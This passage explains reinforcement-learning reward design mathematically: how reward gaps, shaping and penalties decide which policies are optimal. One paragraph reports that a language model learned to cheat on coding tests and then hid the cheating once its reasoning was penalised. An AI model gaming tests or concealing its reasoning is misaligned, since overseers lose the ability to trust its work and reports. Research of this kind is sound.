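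### Bonuses for randomness

Some algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its choices more evenly across actions. Scherer and colleagues explain that this bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference policy chooses uniformly at random. The size of the rewards therefore matters here too. Skalse and colleagues characterise all the changes to a reward function that leave the optimal policy with this bonus unchanged, and multiplying the rewards by a positive number is generally not one of them.

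They prove the same for a simpler agent, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the optimal Q-value and α is a temperature. Suppose the warehouse robot chooses between routes A and B this way, with α = 1. The Q-values of the two routes differ by 0.71 times the gap between the two reward levels, so the robot takes A about 67% of the time when the levels are (10, 9) and 99.9% of the time when they are (10, 0).

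An entropy bonus and a KL penalty are equivalent only if the task never ends. With n available actions and a coefficient α, they differ by the constant α·log n at every step, which cancels in a continuing task. When the agent can end the episode, the bonus never lowers the reward and so favours long episodes, while the penalty never raises it and so favours short ones.

### Curved functions of the return

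An agent can also maximise the expected value of a curved function of the return, for example to avoid risk. Suppose a task lasts four undiscounted steps. A cautious plan always produces one good event. A risky plan produces four good events with probability 0.3 and none otherwise, an average of 1.2. An agent that maximises expected return takes the risky plan for any r above s.

Now suppose the agent maximises the expected square root of its return. With levels (1, 0), the cautious plan scores 1 and the risky one scores 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the agent chooses the cautious plan. With levels (10, 9), the cautious plan returns 37 and the risky one returns 40 or 36. Their expected square roots are about 6.083 and 6.097, so the agent chooses the risky plan. The extra 9 per step moves all the returns to a part of the square-root curve that is almost straight, where the agent is nearly indifferent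 to risk.

Multiplying both reward levels by the same positive number does not change the agent's choice if it maximises the expected square root of the return, but it can with other functions. For example, an agent that maximises the expected value of −exp(−G), where G is the return, is cautious with levels (1, 0) but takes the risk with (0.1, 0). The sizes of the levels don't matter if the task gives a single undiscounted reward, because the return can then take only two values and any increasing function of the return ranks policies by their probability of earning the higher reward.

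## Three or more reward values: how the gaps choose the policy

With a third reward level, the order of the rewards alone no longer determines the optimal policy, even in a continuing task where the agent maximises only expected return. Humphrys shows this with an example in which the agent chooses between two actions. Action a leads to the worst reward, r3, four times in a row, then to the best reward, r1, once, and then to the middle reward, r2, forever, while action b leads to r2 forever. The warehouse robot would face this choice if it earned r2 per step for sorting small parcels but could leave the sorting table for four steps, earning r3 on each, to fetch a crate worth r1.

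From the sixth step on, the two actions earn the same, so only the first five steps matter. Compared with b, action a loses r2 − r3 on each of four steps and gains r1 − r2 on the fifth:

Q(a) − Q(b) = γ⁴(r1 − r2) − (1 + γ + γ² + γ³)(r2 − r3)

Action a is therefore better when

(r1 − r2)/(r2 − r3) > (1 + γ + γ² + γ³)/γ⁴

The left side is the ratio of the two gaps, which the designer chooses, and the right side depends only on the discount factor. The ordering r1 > r2 > r3 makes both gaps positive but does not determine their ratio. Humphrys describes the switch in words, and the table gives the switching points for r3 = 0 and r2 = 1.

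| γ | Gap ratio at the switching point | Action a is better if r1 is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 4 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 4.10 | 5.10 |
| 0.9 | 5.24 | 6.24 |
| 0.7 | 10.55 | 11.55 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 31 |

(Without discounting both returns are infinite, but the difference between them is still finite.)

A shorter-sighted agent needs a larger prize because the losses come first. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.5 cuts the total weight of the four losses by about half, from 3.439 to 1.875, but cuts the weight of the prize by a factor of about ten, from 0.656 to 0.0625. The switching point would be the same if the robot could go back for another crate after each trip, because whether one trip gains or loses doesn't depend on the others.

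In W-learning, Humphrys's system in which several agents compete to control one body, widening a reward gap always strengthens a two-level agent but can weaken a three-level one. Suppose the agent in this example prefers b while the leader keeps taking a. At γ = 0.9, with r2 = 1 and r3 = 0, the agent's expected loss is 2.78 if r1 is 2 and 0.81 if r1 is 5. When r1 is above 6.24, the agent also prefers a, so it loses nothing and stops competing. Humphrys concludes that the reliable way to strengthen such an agent is to multiply all its rewards by the same number, which scales its W-values without changing its policy.

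### One free number

In a continuing task, the discounted weights of three levels add up to 1/(1 − γ), so we can replace W3 in the value formula with 1/(1 − γ) − W1 − W2. This gives

V = r3/(1 − γ) + (r1 − r3)·(W1 + m·W2), where m = (r2 − r3)/(r1 − r3)

The middle ratio m is the position of the middle level r2 between the other two, close to 0 if r2 is near the worst level and close to 1 if it is near the best. As with two levels, the first term is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by value is the same as ranking them by W1 + m·W2. Any three levels are therefore equivalent to 1, m and 0. In the crate example at γ = 0.9, the robot should fetch the crate when m is below about 0.16.

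The lecture notes from Dublin City University point out that −100 is only a small punishment if most rewards are +1,000. To make an agent avoid an event, they suggest a punishment of −1,000 with all positive rewards below 100. If the other two levels are 100 and 0, changing the punishment from −100 to −1,000 raises m from 0.5 to about 0.91. The agent is close to maximising the weight of the best level alone when m is near 0, and close to maximising W1 + W2 when m is near 1, which is the same as minimising the weight of the worst level.

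A positive affine change can move any two reward levels to any other two in the same order. Choosing the new values of two levels fixes the multiplier and the constant, which determine the remaining levels. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for a good event, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a bad one. If we change the first two levels to 10 and 5, the third has to become 0 to keep m at 0.5. Once the order of the levels is fixed, two levels therefore leave no free numbers, three leave one, and k leave k − 2. In an episodic task where the agent can affect the length of an episode, adding a constant can change the optimal policy. Only the multiplier is then available, so k levels leave k − 1 free numbers.

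### Switching points

Suppose the warehouse robot now delivers one parcel per step and has four speed settings. A parcel that arrives intact and on time earns 1, one that arrives intact but late earns m, and a broken one earns 0. At γ = 0.9, the discount weights add up to 10.

| Setting | Weight of on time | Weight of late | Weight of broken | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
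| Brisk | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 + 5m |
| Careful | 1 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1 + 7.5m |
| Slow | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10m |

Plotted against m, each setting's value is a straight line with intercept W1 and slope W2. The highest line at each m gives the best achievable value. Fast is best up to m = 0.4, brisk from 0.4 to 0.6, and slow above 0.6. The robot's optimal speed changes only when m crosses one of these thresholds, so moving m from 0.39 to 0.41 changes it but moving m from 0.41 to 0.59 does not. Weng's two-state example from earlier has a single switching point at m = 0.8, because always choosing action a is worth 2m and always choosing b is worth 1.6.

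The graph of the best value is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as m rises. In the speed example, the slope goes from 0 to 5 to 10. Any maximum of straight lines is convex, because a line can only overtake the highest one from below if it is steeper. If there are finitely many states and actions, the graph also has finitely many straight pieces, because for each m some optimal policy doesn't randomise. With S states and A actions in each, there are at most A to the power S such policies, and fewer switching points than that. If the robot could choose any speed in a continuous range, the optimal speed could instead change gradually with m.

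The same graph also appears in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where each step gives a list of numbers, one per objective, and a set of weights combines them into one reward. Weng's lists fit this framework because they have one entry per reward level, and each level's value is the weight on its entry. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine whose operator knows how many kilos of each mineral a policy will produce but not the day's prices. The kilos correspond to discounted weights and the prices to reward levels.

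Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal value in every state is convex and piecewise linear in the weights on the objectives. To prove convexity, they repeatedly apply the Bellman equation as an update rule for two sets of weights and an average of the two, without comparing policies. After any number of updates, the value for the averaged weights is no higher than the same average of the other two values, so this also holds for the optimal values, to which the updates converge.

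The careful setting breaks fewer parcels than brisk and delivers more on time than slow, but it is never optimal because a random mixture of brisk and slow does better. A robot that chooses brisk on a third of its steps and slow on the rest has weights of 1, 8.33 and 0.67, so it delivers as many parcels on time as the careful setting and breaks fewer. The survey gives a similar example of a mine owner who prefers a site with some of two minerals to sites that each have only one. If the mixed site yields too little, no mineral prices make it the most profitable.

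A designer who wants a particular mixture of brisk and slow cannot make it the only optimal policy by changing m. At m = 0.6, brisk, slow and every mixture of them have a value of 6. At any other m, a mixture is worse than one of the two settings alone. Park and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose rewards on two objectives are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). They want to maximise the lower of the two expected rewards, which means choosing each of the first two actions half the time. With equal weights on the objectives, this policy is optimal, but so is always taking the first action, which gives no reward on the second objective. They add an entropy bonus to make the agent randomise.

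Adding reward levels adds dimensions to the same picture. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) notes that the set of achievable values in a multi-objective problem is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. There is always an optimal policy whose values lie at one of the corners. The space of possible rewards also divides into regions, one for each policy that is ever optimal. With four levels there are two free numbers, so these regions are polygons on a plane, and the switching points become the edges between them.

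*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) uses this structure to find all the policies that are optimal for some reward function. The algorithm starts with one reward function and its optimal policy, then finds the inequalities on the rewards that keep that policy optimal. Each inequality gives a possible boundary. The algorithm picks a reward function just across a boundary, finds the optimal policy there, and repeats until it has mapped all the regions. With three levels, every inequality is an upper or lower limit on m. For the brisk setting to be optimal, m must be at least 0.4 from the comparison with fast and at most 0.6 from the comparison with slow. The comparison with careful requires m to be at most 0.8, which doesn't narrow the range further.

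### Raising one level

If a designer raises one level and leaves the others alone, the discounted weight of that level in the optimal policy can't fall. Let A be any policy that is optimal before the change and B any policy that is optimal after it. Write V for values under the old rewards, and suppose level j rises by δ. Since A was optimal before the change,

V(A) ≥ V(B)

The change adds δ·Wj to the value of each policy, and B is optimal after it, so

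V(B) + δ·Wj(B) ≥ V(A) + δ·Wj(A)

Adding the two inequalities cancels V(A) and V(B) and leaves δ·Wj(B) ≥ δ·Wj(A). Since δ is positive, Wj(B) ≥ Wj(A). The proof doesn't use the total of the weights, so it also covers episodic tasks. By the same argument, lowering a level never increases its weight.

This does not limit how the other levels change. Suppose the robot earns 2 for an on-time parcel, 1 for a late one and 0 for a broken one. Then m is 0.5 and the brisk setting is optimal. If the designer raises the on-time reward from 2 to 3, m falls to 0.33 and the fast setting becomes optimal. The weight of on-time parcels rises from 3 to 5, as the proof requires, but the weight of broken parcels also rises, from 2 to 5.

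The guarantee applies only when a single level changes. Going from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 1.2, 0) raises the reward for late parcels, but m falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the weight of late parcels drops from 5 to 0. The guarantee also applies only to discounted weight, so an agent might respond to a higher reward by earning it sooner but less often.

### The middle ratio as a probability

With reward levels 1, m and 0, a lottery that pays the best reward with probability p and the worst one otherwise has an expected reward of p. It is worth the same as getting the middle reward for certain when p = m.

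Expected-utility theory defines the value of an intermediate outcome by comparing it with gambles between a better outcome and a worse one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) restates the theory's four axioms, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, for reinforcement learning. Continuity is the most important axiom here. If someone likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Together the axioms imply that the person prefers options with higher expected utility, for some utility function that is unique up to a positive affine change.

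Bowling and colleagues also show how to express the relative size of two gaps using only preferences between gambles. Applied to three levels, their method makes the upper gap α times the lower one if the middle outcome is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability 1/(1 + α) and the worst otherwise. In the crate example at γ = 0.9, the optimal policy switches at α = 5.24, which corresponds to a probability of 0.16. A designer who would give up a guaranteed middle outcome for a 10% chance of the best one and a 90% chance of the worst should therefore want the robot to fetch the crate.

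Designers can choose m this way before they know which policies are possible, provided the outcomes happen at the same time and they are willing to judge gambles. By the same calculation, if a language model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, answering is better than abstaining when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ).

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom about how delay affects preferences, which lets them build the utility of a whole history from rewards for single steps. The designer can multiply all these rewards by the same positive number without changing the preferences, but has no other freedom in choosing them. Adding a constant to every reward could change which history is better, as in episodic tasks, because the theorem compares histories of different lengths.

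### Jumps in the optimal policy

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) formally analyzes these jumps for any change to a reward function, with a focus on language models. Xu assumes a discount factor below 1, compact sets of states and actions, and rewards and transition probabilities that vary continuously. Compactness and continuity hold automatically when the sets are finite, as they are for language models, which choose from a finite vocabulary and produce texts of limited length.

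Under these assumptions, if no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal Q-value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). By Xu's main continuity theorem, the optimal policy also varies continuously with the rewards if every state has only one best action under the original reward function and all those close to it. With finitely many actions, a small enough change in the rewards therefore leaves the policy unchanged.

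Suppose the best action's Q-value exceeds the runner-up's by at least Δ in every state. The bound on Q-values then implies that changing each reward by less than Δ(1 − γ)/2 can't alter the optimal policy. In the crate example with γ = 0.9 and r1 = 7, action a leads by about 0.50, so changes below 0.025 are safe. The limit is this small because it covers the worst combination of changes to all the rewards. If only r1 changes, it can fall by 0.76 before the policy switches.

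Ties make the policy jump because, when two or more actions are equally good in some state, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make one of them the only optimal action. Xu shows this by adding ε to the Q-value of one tied action, then using the Bellman equation to find rewards that would produce the new Q-values. These differ from the old rewards by at most (1 + γ)ε. If the agent had been choosing evenly among n tied actions, it now has to move (n − 1)/n of its probability at once.

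The achievable value changes continuously even where the optimal policy switches abruptly. At m = 0.41, the fast setting is worth 5 and the brisk one 5.05, so a robot that still uses fast loses only 1% of the achievable value, but it breaks half its parcels instead of a fifth. An engineer who watched only the total reward could easily miss the extra breakage.

Xu's proof changes the rewards of individual states and actions, which generally changes the event rule or adds new levels. Changing only the values of existing levels is more limited. With two levels in a continuing task, tied policies have the same W1 and stay tied whatever the values are. With three levels, tied policies stay tied when m changes only if they have the same W1 and the same W2. When only a language model's final answer is graded, changing the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 2 therefore breaks none of the many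 ties between responses. This qualifies Xu's argument that such grading makes language models especially fragile because so many different responses earn the same reward.

A new reward level can break ties between optimal policies. If a designer adds a bonus for correct answers in a required format, only answers that are both correct and well formatted remain optimal, however small the bonus. (Extra levels don't always have this effect, since potential-based shaping can add many of them without changing the optimal policy.) Xu calls such additions tie-breakers and gives the example of a method by Aggarwal and Welleck, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token by which the model's reasoning misses a target length. The models learned to control the length of their reasoning without losing accuracy. However, this penalty can do more than break ties, because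 a correct answer that misses the target by more than about 3,300 tokens gets a lower reward than a wrong answer of exactly the right length.

An entropy bonus removes the jumps. Xu proves that with a bonus of coefficient α, changing the rewards by at most ε moves at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)) of the agent's probability between actions in any state. The policy can still change quickly if α is small. A KL penalty has a similar effect. With a coefficient of 0.001, the odds formula from the previous section gives probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7% for two answers that started equally likely and differ in reward by 0.005.

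The evidence from trained models is much weaker than the mathematics, and most of it is Xu's interpretation of other groups' results. In one case, OpenAI's o3-mini learned to cheat on coding tasks when the grader checked only whether tests passed, and attempts to cheat reached nearly 80%. When researchers also penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the model learned to hide the cheating. Xu sees this as a jump between two strategies but acknowledges that the size of the reward change is unknown. The result doesn't test the theorem, because a large change can alter the optimal policy without any tie.

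Xu also ran an experiment with a 72-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5-VL, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. Slightly modifying the safety reward model led to large differences on safety and human-values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. But the experiment compares individual trained models, and Xu notes elsewhere that training noise makes results vary between runs. The training also included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, so the optimal policy would change steeply but continuously with the rewards, rather than jump. Xu says the theory still "lacks systematic empirical validation".

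A reward model that scores answers on a continuous scale can give almost every answer its own level. Since k levels leave k − 2 free numbers, nobody chose most of the gaps between these levels, and some of the gaps are noise. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models are oversensitive in this way, and groups their scores into a few levels. Training on the grouped scores produced better policies. The experiments used only one base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one training algorithm, and the paper warns that coarser rewards may slow learning.

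## What the number of reward values can and cannot express

We can infer little about which policies are optimal from the number of reward levels alone. If designers can also change the event rule, they can switch between two levels and many without changing the optimal policies.

### Adding levels without effect

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where Φ is called the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

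To see why, follow one run of a continuing task through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted shaping terms add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and every later potential cancels in the same way. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every run from s₀ by Φ(s₀), which preserves the ranking of all policies from that state.

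Suppose the warehouse robot works in a corridor with positions 0 to 3 and moves forward or back at each step. Moving forward from position 3 delivers a parcel, earns a reward of 1 and returns the robot to position 0. Every other move earns 0, and moving back from position 0 leaves the robot where it is. The table shows the rewards after shaping with γ = 0.9, using the position number as the potential.

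| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 3 to 0, delivering | 1 | −2 |
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | −1.2 |

The reward now has eight levels instead of two, and a delivery earns the lowest, but the optimal policy is still to keep moving forward. One trip from position 0 has a discounted return of 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.7 − 0.729 × 2 = 0.729, the same as a single reward of 1 on the fourth step. Eight levels normally leave six numbers free to choose, but here the potential determines all six. If the designer lowered only the delivery reward, from −2 to below −3, the robot would stop delivering.

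The cancellation applies to the whole future, so the shaping rewards in a single loop need not add up to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* makes this point against a common simplification. Going from position 1 to 2 and back earns 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.19. Repeating the loop forever earns −1, which equals −Φ(1).

A bonus for progress with no matching penalty for going back is not potential-based. In a 2016 lecture on *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Klassen gives an undiscounted example in which each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding 3 for each step towards the goal makes the reward 2 for a step forward and −1 for a step back, so the agent can gain 1 from every round trip and never finish. Subtracting 3 for each step back restores the original total of −2 per round trip. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into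 this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

The cancellation also explains why the potential has to be zero where an episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that shaping subtracts each potential one step after adding it. A potential added on the last step would never be subtracted, because no step follows.

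Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the added rewards are not potential-based, they make the wrong policies optimal for some environment and some original reward function. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* adds that positive affine changes are an exception, since they are also safe in continuing tasks. The converse matters to a designer who wants a guarantee for every environment, but many more changes are safe in a single known environment.

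### All the changes that keep the optimal policies

Skalse and colleagues describe all the reward changes that preserve the set of optimal policies in a given environment. The designer picks any number Ψ(s) for each state as its new optimal value. An action's score is its expected new reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state. The new rewards have the same optimal policies as the old ones if and only if, for some choice of Ψ, every action that was optimal in a state scores exactly Ψ(s) and every other action scores less. Ψ then solves the Bellman optimality equation for the new rewards.

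Potential-based shaping is a special case that also preserves how much worse each suboptimal action is than the best one. The general rule allows that gap to be any positive size.

The simplest choice is Ψ = 0 in every state. Optimal actions must then have an average reward of 0 and all others an average below 0, so the designer can assign a reward of 0 to every optimal action and −1 to everything else. Two levels are therefore always enough to reproduce the optimal policies of a reward function in a known environment. However, the designer needs to know the optimal actions to write the event rule, which means solving the task before writing the reward function.

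These two-level rewards can also change how the remaining policies compare. In the corridor, a robot that stays at position 0 and one that shuttles between positions 0 and 1 originally tie because neither delivers anything. With the new rewards, the first has a value of −10 and the second about −4.74. Skalse and colleagues show that a designer who wants to keep every preference between gambles over whole runs can only multiply the rewards by a positive number, apply shaping with a potential that is the same in every possible starting state, and alter the rewards for moves that can never happen.

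### Replacing levels with coin flips

The rule for safe changes restricts only an action's expected reward. A designer can therefore replace a fixed reward between 0 and 1 with a random reward of 0 or 1 that has the same mean. Toussaint and Storkey (2006) rely on this in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* when they assume that all rewards are 0 or 1. They note that such rewards can produce any expected reward between 0 and 1, which covers the general case after rescaling.

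In the earlier example, the robot with four speed settings earns 1 for a parcel that arrives on time, m for a late one and 0 for a broken one. If m is 0.5, the designer can replace the reward for a late parcel with a fair coin flip that gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The brisk setting has a weight of 3 on on-time parcels and 5 on late ones, so the reward 1 now has a weight of 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5. This equals the brisk setting's value before the change, and the other settings also keep their values.

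The new reward function has two levels, so by the two-level theorem any other pair of values in the same order gives the same optimal policy. For example, brisk is still optimal with rewards of 10 and 9 instead of 1 and 0. The middle ratio still affects the policy, but the designer has moved it out of the reward values and into the coin's probability of heads. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, brisk is worth 6.5 and slow is worth 7, so the robot should slow down. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds the event rule fixed, because changing the coin's probability changes the event rule. With k levels, the k − 2 free numbers become the probabilities of k − 2 coins.

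The agent can also randomly convert each reward to 0 or 1 itself. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown average payouts. Their algorithm estimates each machine's average by counting its successes and failures, which works directly only if every payout is 0 or 1. When a machine pays 0.7, the algorithm therefore records a success with probability 0.7 and a failure otherwise. The chance of recording a success equals the machine's average payout, so their analysis of 0-or-1 payouts extends to any payouts between 0 and 1.

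These replacements are exact only for an agent that maximises expected return. For example, an agent that maximises the expected square root of its return could treat a guaranteed 0.5 differently from a coin flip between 0 and 1.

Toussaint and Storkey go further and express the whole return as the probability of a single success. They replace the endless task with one that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ and gives a single reward of 0 or 1 at its last step. A policy receives a reward of 1 with probability (1 − γ)V, where V is its value in the original task, so maximising this probability also maximises the discounted return. With the fair coin and γ = 0.9, the brisk setting succeeds with probability 0.55, and the fast and slow settings each succeed with probability 0.5.

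Episodic tasks need one more step, because rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 also changes the implicit reward of zero after an episode ends. For example, if the original rewards are −1 and 1, this zero becomes 0.5. *Reducing Scalar Rewards to Binary Success*, a Stanford student report by Abraham, uses a similar construction and treats the end of an episode as a success with probability one half.

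### Rewards restricted to a fixed 0 or 1

Two reward levels express less if the designer cannot use random rewards. Suppose an agent presses one of three buttons, each of which gives a fixed reward. Ranking the buttons strictly from best to worst takes three different values. In larger problems, it can be hard to work out whether suitable rewards exist.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, studies this problem for a designer who knows the environment and lists pairs of policies, stating which policy in each pair should be better. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the policy's discounted visit count, so each pair gives a linear inequality that the rewards must satisfy. Linear programming, a standard method for such systems, either finds suitable rewards or shows that there are none. The program requires the better policy's value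 in each pair to exceed the other's by at least ε and makes ε as large as possible, which stops it from setting every reward to zero. The running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the list and the size of the environment.

The designer may instead supply a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal while every other policy is worse. Comparing each acceptable policy with every unacceptable one could require an enormous number of inequalities. Abel and colleagues compare the acceptable policies only with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because any policy that is not optimal can be improved one state at a time until it is. Improving an unacceptable policy this way must produce a fringe policy before it produces an acceptable one, unless the policy is already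 in the fringe. So if the acceptable policies are better than every fringe policy, they are also better than every other unacceptable policy.

One experiment tested the method on a small grid with a flag and a fire, where the agent's moves slip sideways 35% of the time. The targets were two policies that keep the agent extremely cautious near the fire. With the designed rewards, Q-learning quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual rewards of 1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it came close but did not match them exactly on average, because those rewards favour slightly different behaviour.

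If every reward must be 0 or 1, finding a reward function that satisfies a list of policy comparisons becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Abel and colleagues prove this by translating an NP-hard logic puzzle into a reward-design problem. The puzzle is to assign true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition names three variables and requires either at least one to be true or at least one to be false.

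In the translated problem, the agent makes a single choice. Each action leads at random to one of several final states, which pay 0 or 1, so an action's value is its chance of reaching a state that pays 1. The translation has three parts:

- Two reference actions, "low" and "high", each lead to a state of their own. Requiring high to be better than low forces their rewards to be 1 and 0.
- Each variable gets a "true" state and a "false" state, and an action that reaches each of them half the time. Requiring this action to be better than low and worse than high forces exactly one of the two states to pay 1. The rewards therefore set the variable to true or false.
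- Each condition gets an action that reaches the "true" states of its three variables with equal probability. If at least one variable has to be true, this action must be better than low. If at least one has to be false, it must be worse than high.

Suitable rewards exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to find them would also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

A third reward level makes these particular problems trivial. If 0.5 is also allowed, the designer can assign it to every state except the two reference states, and all the requirements hold whether or not the puzzle has a solution. Choosing each of those states' rewards by a fair coin flip between 0 and 1 would also work. The difficulty therefore comes from requiring each state to have a fixed reward of 0 or 1. Abel and colleagues conclude that efficient reward design needs infinitely many reward values, but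 their proof covers only two values and does not settle how hard the problem is with three or more.

### Tasks that no reward function can express

Some tasks cannot be expressed with any number of reward levels. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, where a policy is acceptable if it chooses a different action in each state. For example, a robot might alternate between two loading bays and label a parcel red or blue at each visit. Either bay can have either colour, as long as the two colours differ.

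Write RB for the policy that uses red at the first bay and blue at the second, and name the other policies in the same way. The rewards a policy collects at one bay depend only on the colour it uses there, so

V(RB) + V(BR) = V(RR) + V(BB)

The values of RR and BB add up to the same total as the values of RB and BR, because each sum counts the value of using red and the value of using blue once at each bay. If RB and BR are both optimal with value V*, that total is 2V*. Neither RR nor BB can be worth more than V*, so both are optimal too. This argument holds for any number of reward levels.

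The obstacle is that the reward at one bay cannot depend on the colour used at the other. If the state also recorded the colour of the last label, two reward levels would be enough: 1 for a different colour and 0 for the same one. Abel and colleagues mention a similar task on a grid, where the agent may choose any of the four directions but should always move in the same one. If the state contains only the agent's position, no reward function makes these four policies better than all the others.

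When a reward function cannot make every acceptable policy optimal, it can sometimes still make them all better than every unacceptable policy. Suppose every labelling policy except BB is acceptable. By the same equation, the three acceptable policies cannot all be optimal unless BB is optimal too. But if red earns 1 and blue earns 0, then at γ = 0.9 the policies RR, RB, BR and BB are worth 10, 5.26, 4.74 and 0 from the first bay. All three acceptable policies are better than BB, although only RR is optimal.

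Abel and colleagues measured how common such failures are by generating 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express. The share that a reward function could express fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them became more different from one another. They caution that these trends may not hold in other environments.

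### Using several reward signals

A second reward signal can separate policies that a single one cannot. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) calls a policy acceptable if its value on each signal reaches a minimum set by the designer. For the two-state task, Miura uses one signal that gives 1 for the second action and another that gives −1 for it, with minimums of 2 and −8. In the labelling example, this means the discounted number of blue labels must be between 2 and 8.

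| Policy | Discounted blue labels | At least 2 | At most 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 0 | No | Yes |
| RB | 4.74 | Yes | Yes |
| BR | 5.26 | Yes | Yes |
| BB | 10 | Yes | No |

Only RB and BR pass both tests, and each signal has just two levels. The improvement comes from having two separate totals, each with its own minimum. The agent's goal has also changed from maximising a single value to meeting both minimums.

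Miura proves that enough signals can separate any set of acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that no policy randomises and no acceptable policy has the same discounted visit counts as an unacceptable one. The possible visit counts form a shape with flat sides, and each policy that doesn't randomise sits at a corner. A signal with its minimum makes a flat cut, which can separate any one corner from the others. One signal per unacceptable policy is therefore always enough, although there can be very many unacceptable policies.

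The guarantee does not cover policies that randomise. A robot that picks a colour at random on every visit has an expected discounted total of 5 blue labels, so it passes both tests even though it repeats the previous colour half the time. More signals of this kind would not help. A robot that flips a coin once to choose between RB and BR, and then keeps to that choice, always alternates colours but has the same expected visit counts, so the two robots get the same value on every such signal.

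## Choosing reward values without knowing the environment

Designers often have to set rewards before they know what the agent will be able to do. It seems they can still follow the advice from Dublin City University to make a punishment much larger if the agent must avoid it. For example, if an action earns 100 half the time and −100 otherwise, changing −100 to −1,000 lowers its expected reward from 0 to −450.

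With finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy minimize the discounted weight of the bad event. If policy A gives the event less weight than policy B, every increase in the penalty helps A relative to B, and a large enough penalty outweighs any advantage B has from other rewards. When some policy never causes the event, the minimum weight is zero and the advice works. But how large the penalty must be depends on the environment.

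### How large a penalty has to be

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers unsafe states that the agent can never leave, with a penalty of C at every step spent there. Other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and nothing happens by chance. Suppose an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps. At best, the agent earns r_max for H steps and −C forever after, while a safe action guarantees at least r_min forever. Comparing the two returns shows that the safe action is better if

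C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With ordinary rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1.87 is enough if disaster follows a fatal mistake within 10 steps. If it can take 50 steps, the penalty has to be about 193, because the agent discounts later disasters more heavily. The designer therefore has to know how long the agent can continue after a fatal mistake.

Chance also affects how large a penalty needs to be. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) study undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. In their four-state example, every ordinary step has a reward of −1. One action leads to the unsafe state, and the other leads to a safe state one step from the goal. Without chance, the safe route has a total reward of −2, so the agent prefers it only if the penalty for the unsafe state exceeds 2. If each action has the other's effect with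 probability p, and the agent stays in the safe state with the same probability each time it tries to leave, the penalty has to exceed (2 − p)/(1 − p) for p below one half. This is about 2.33 at p = 0.25.

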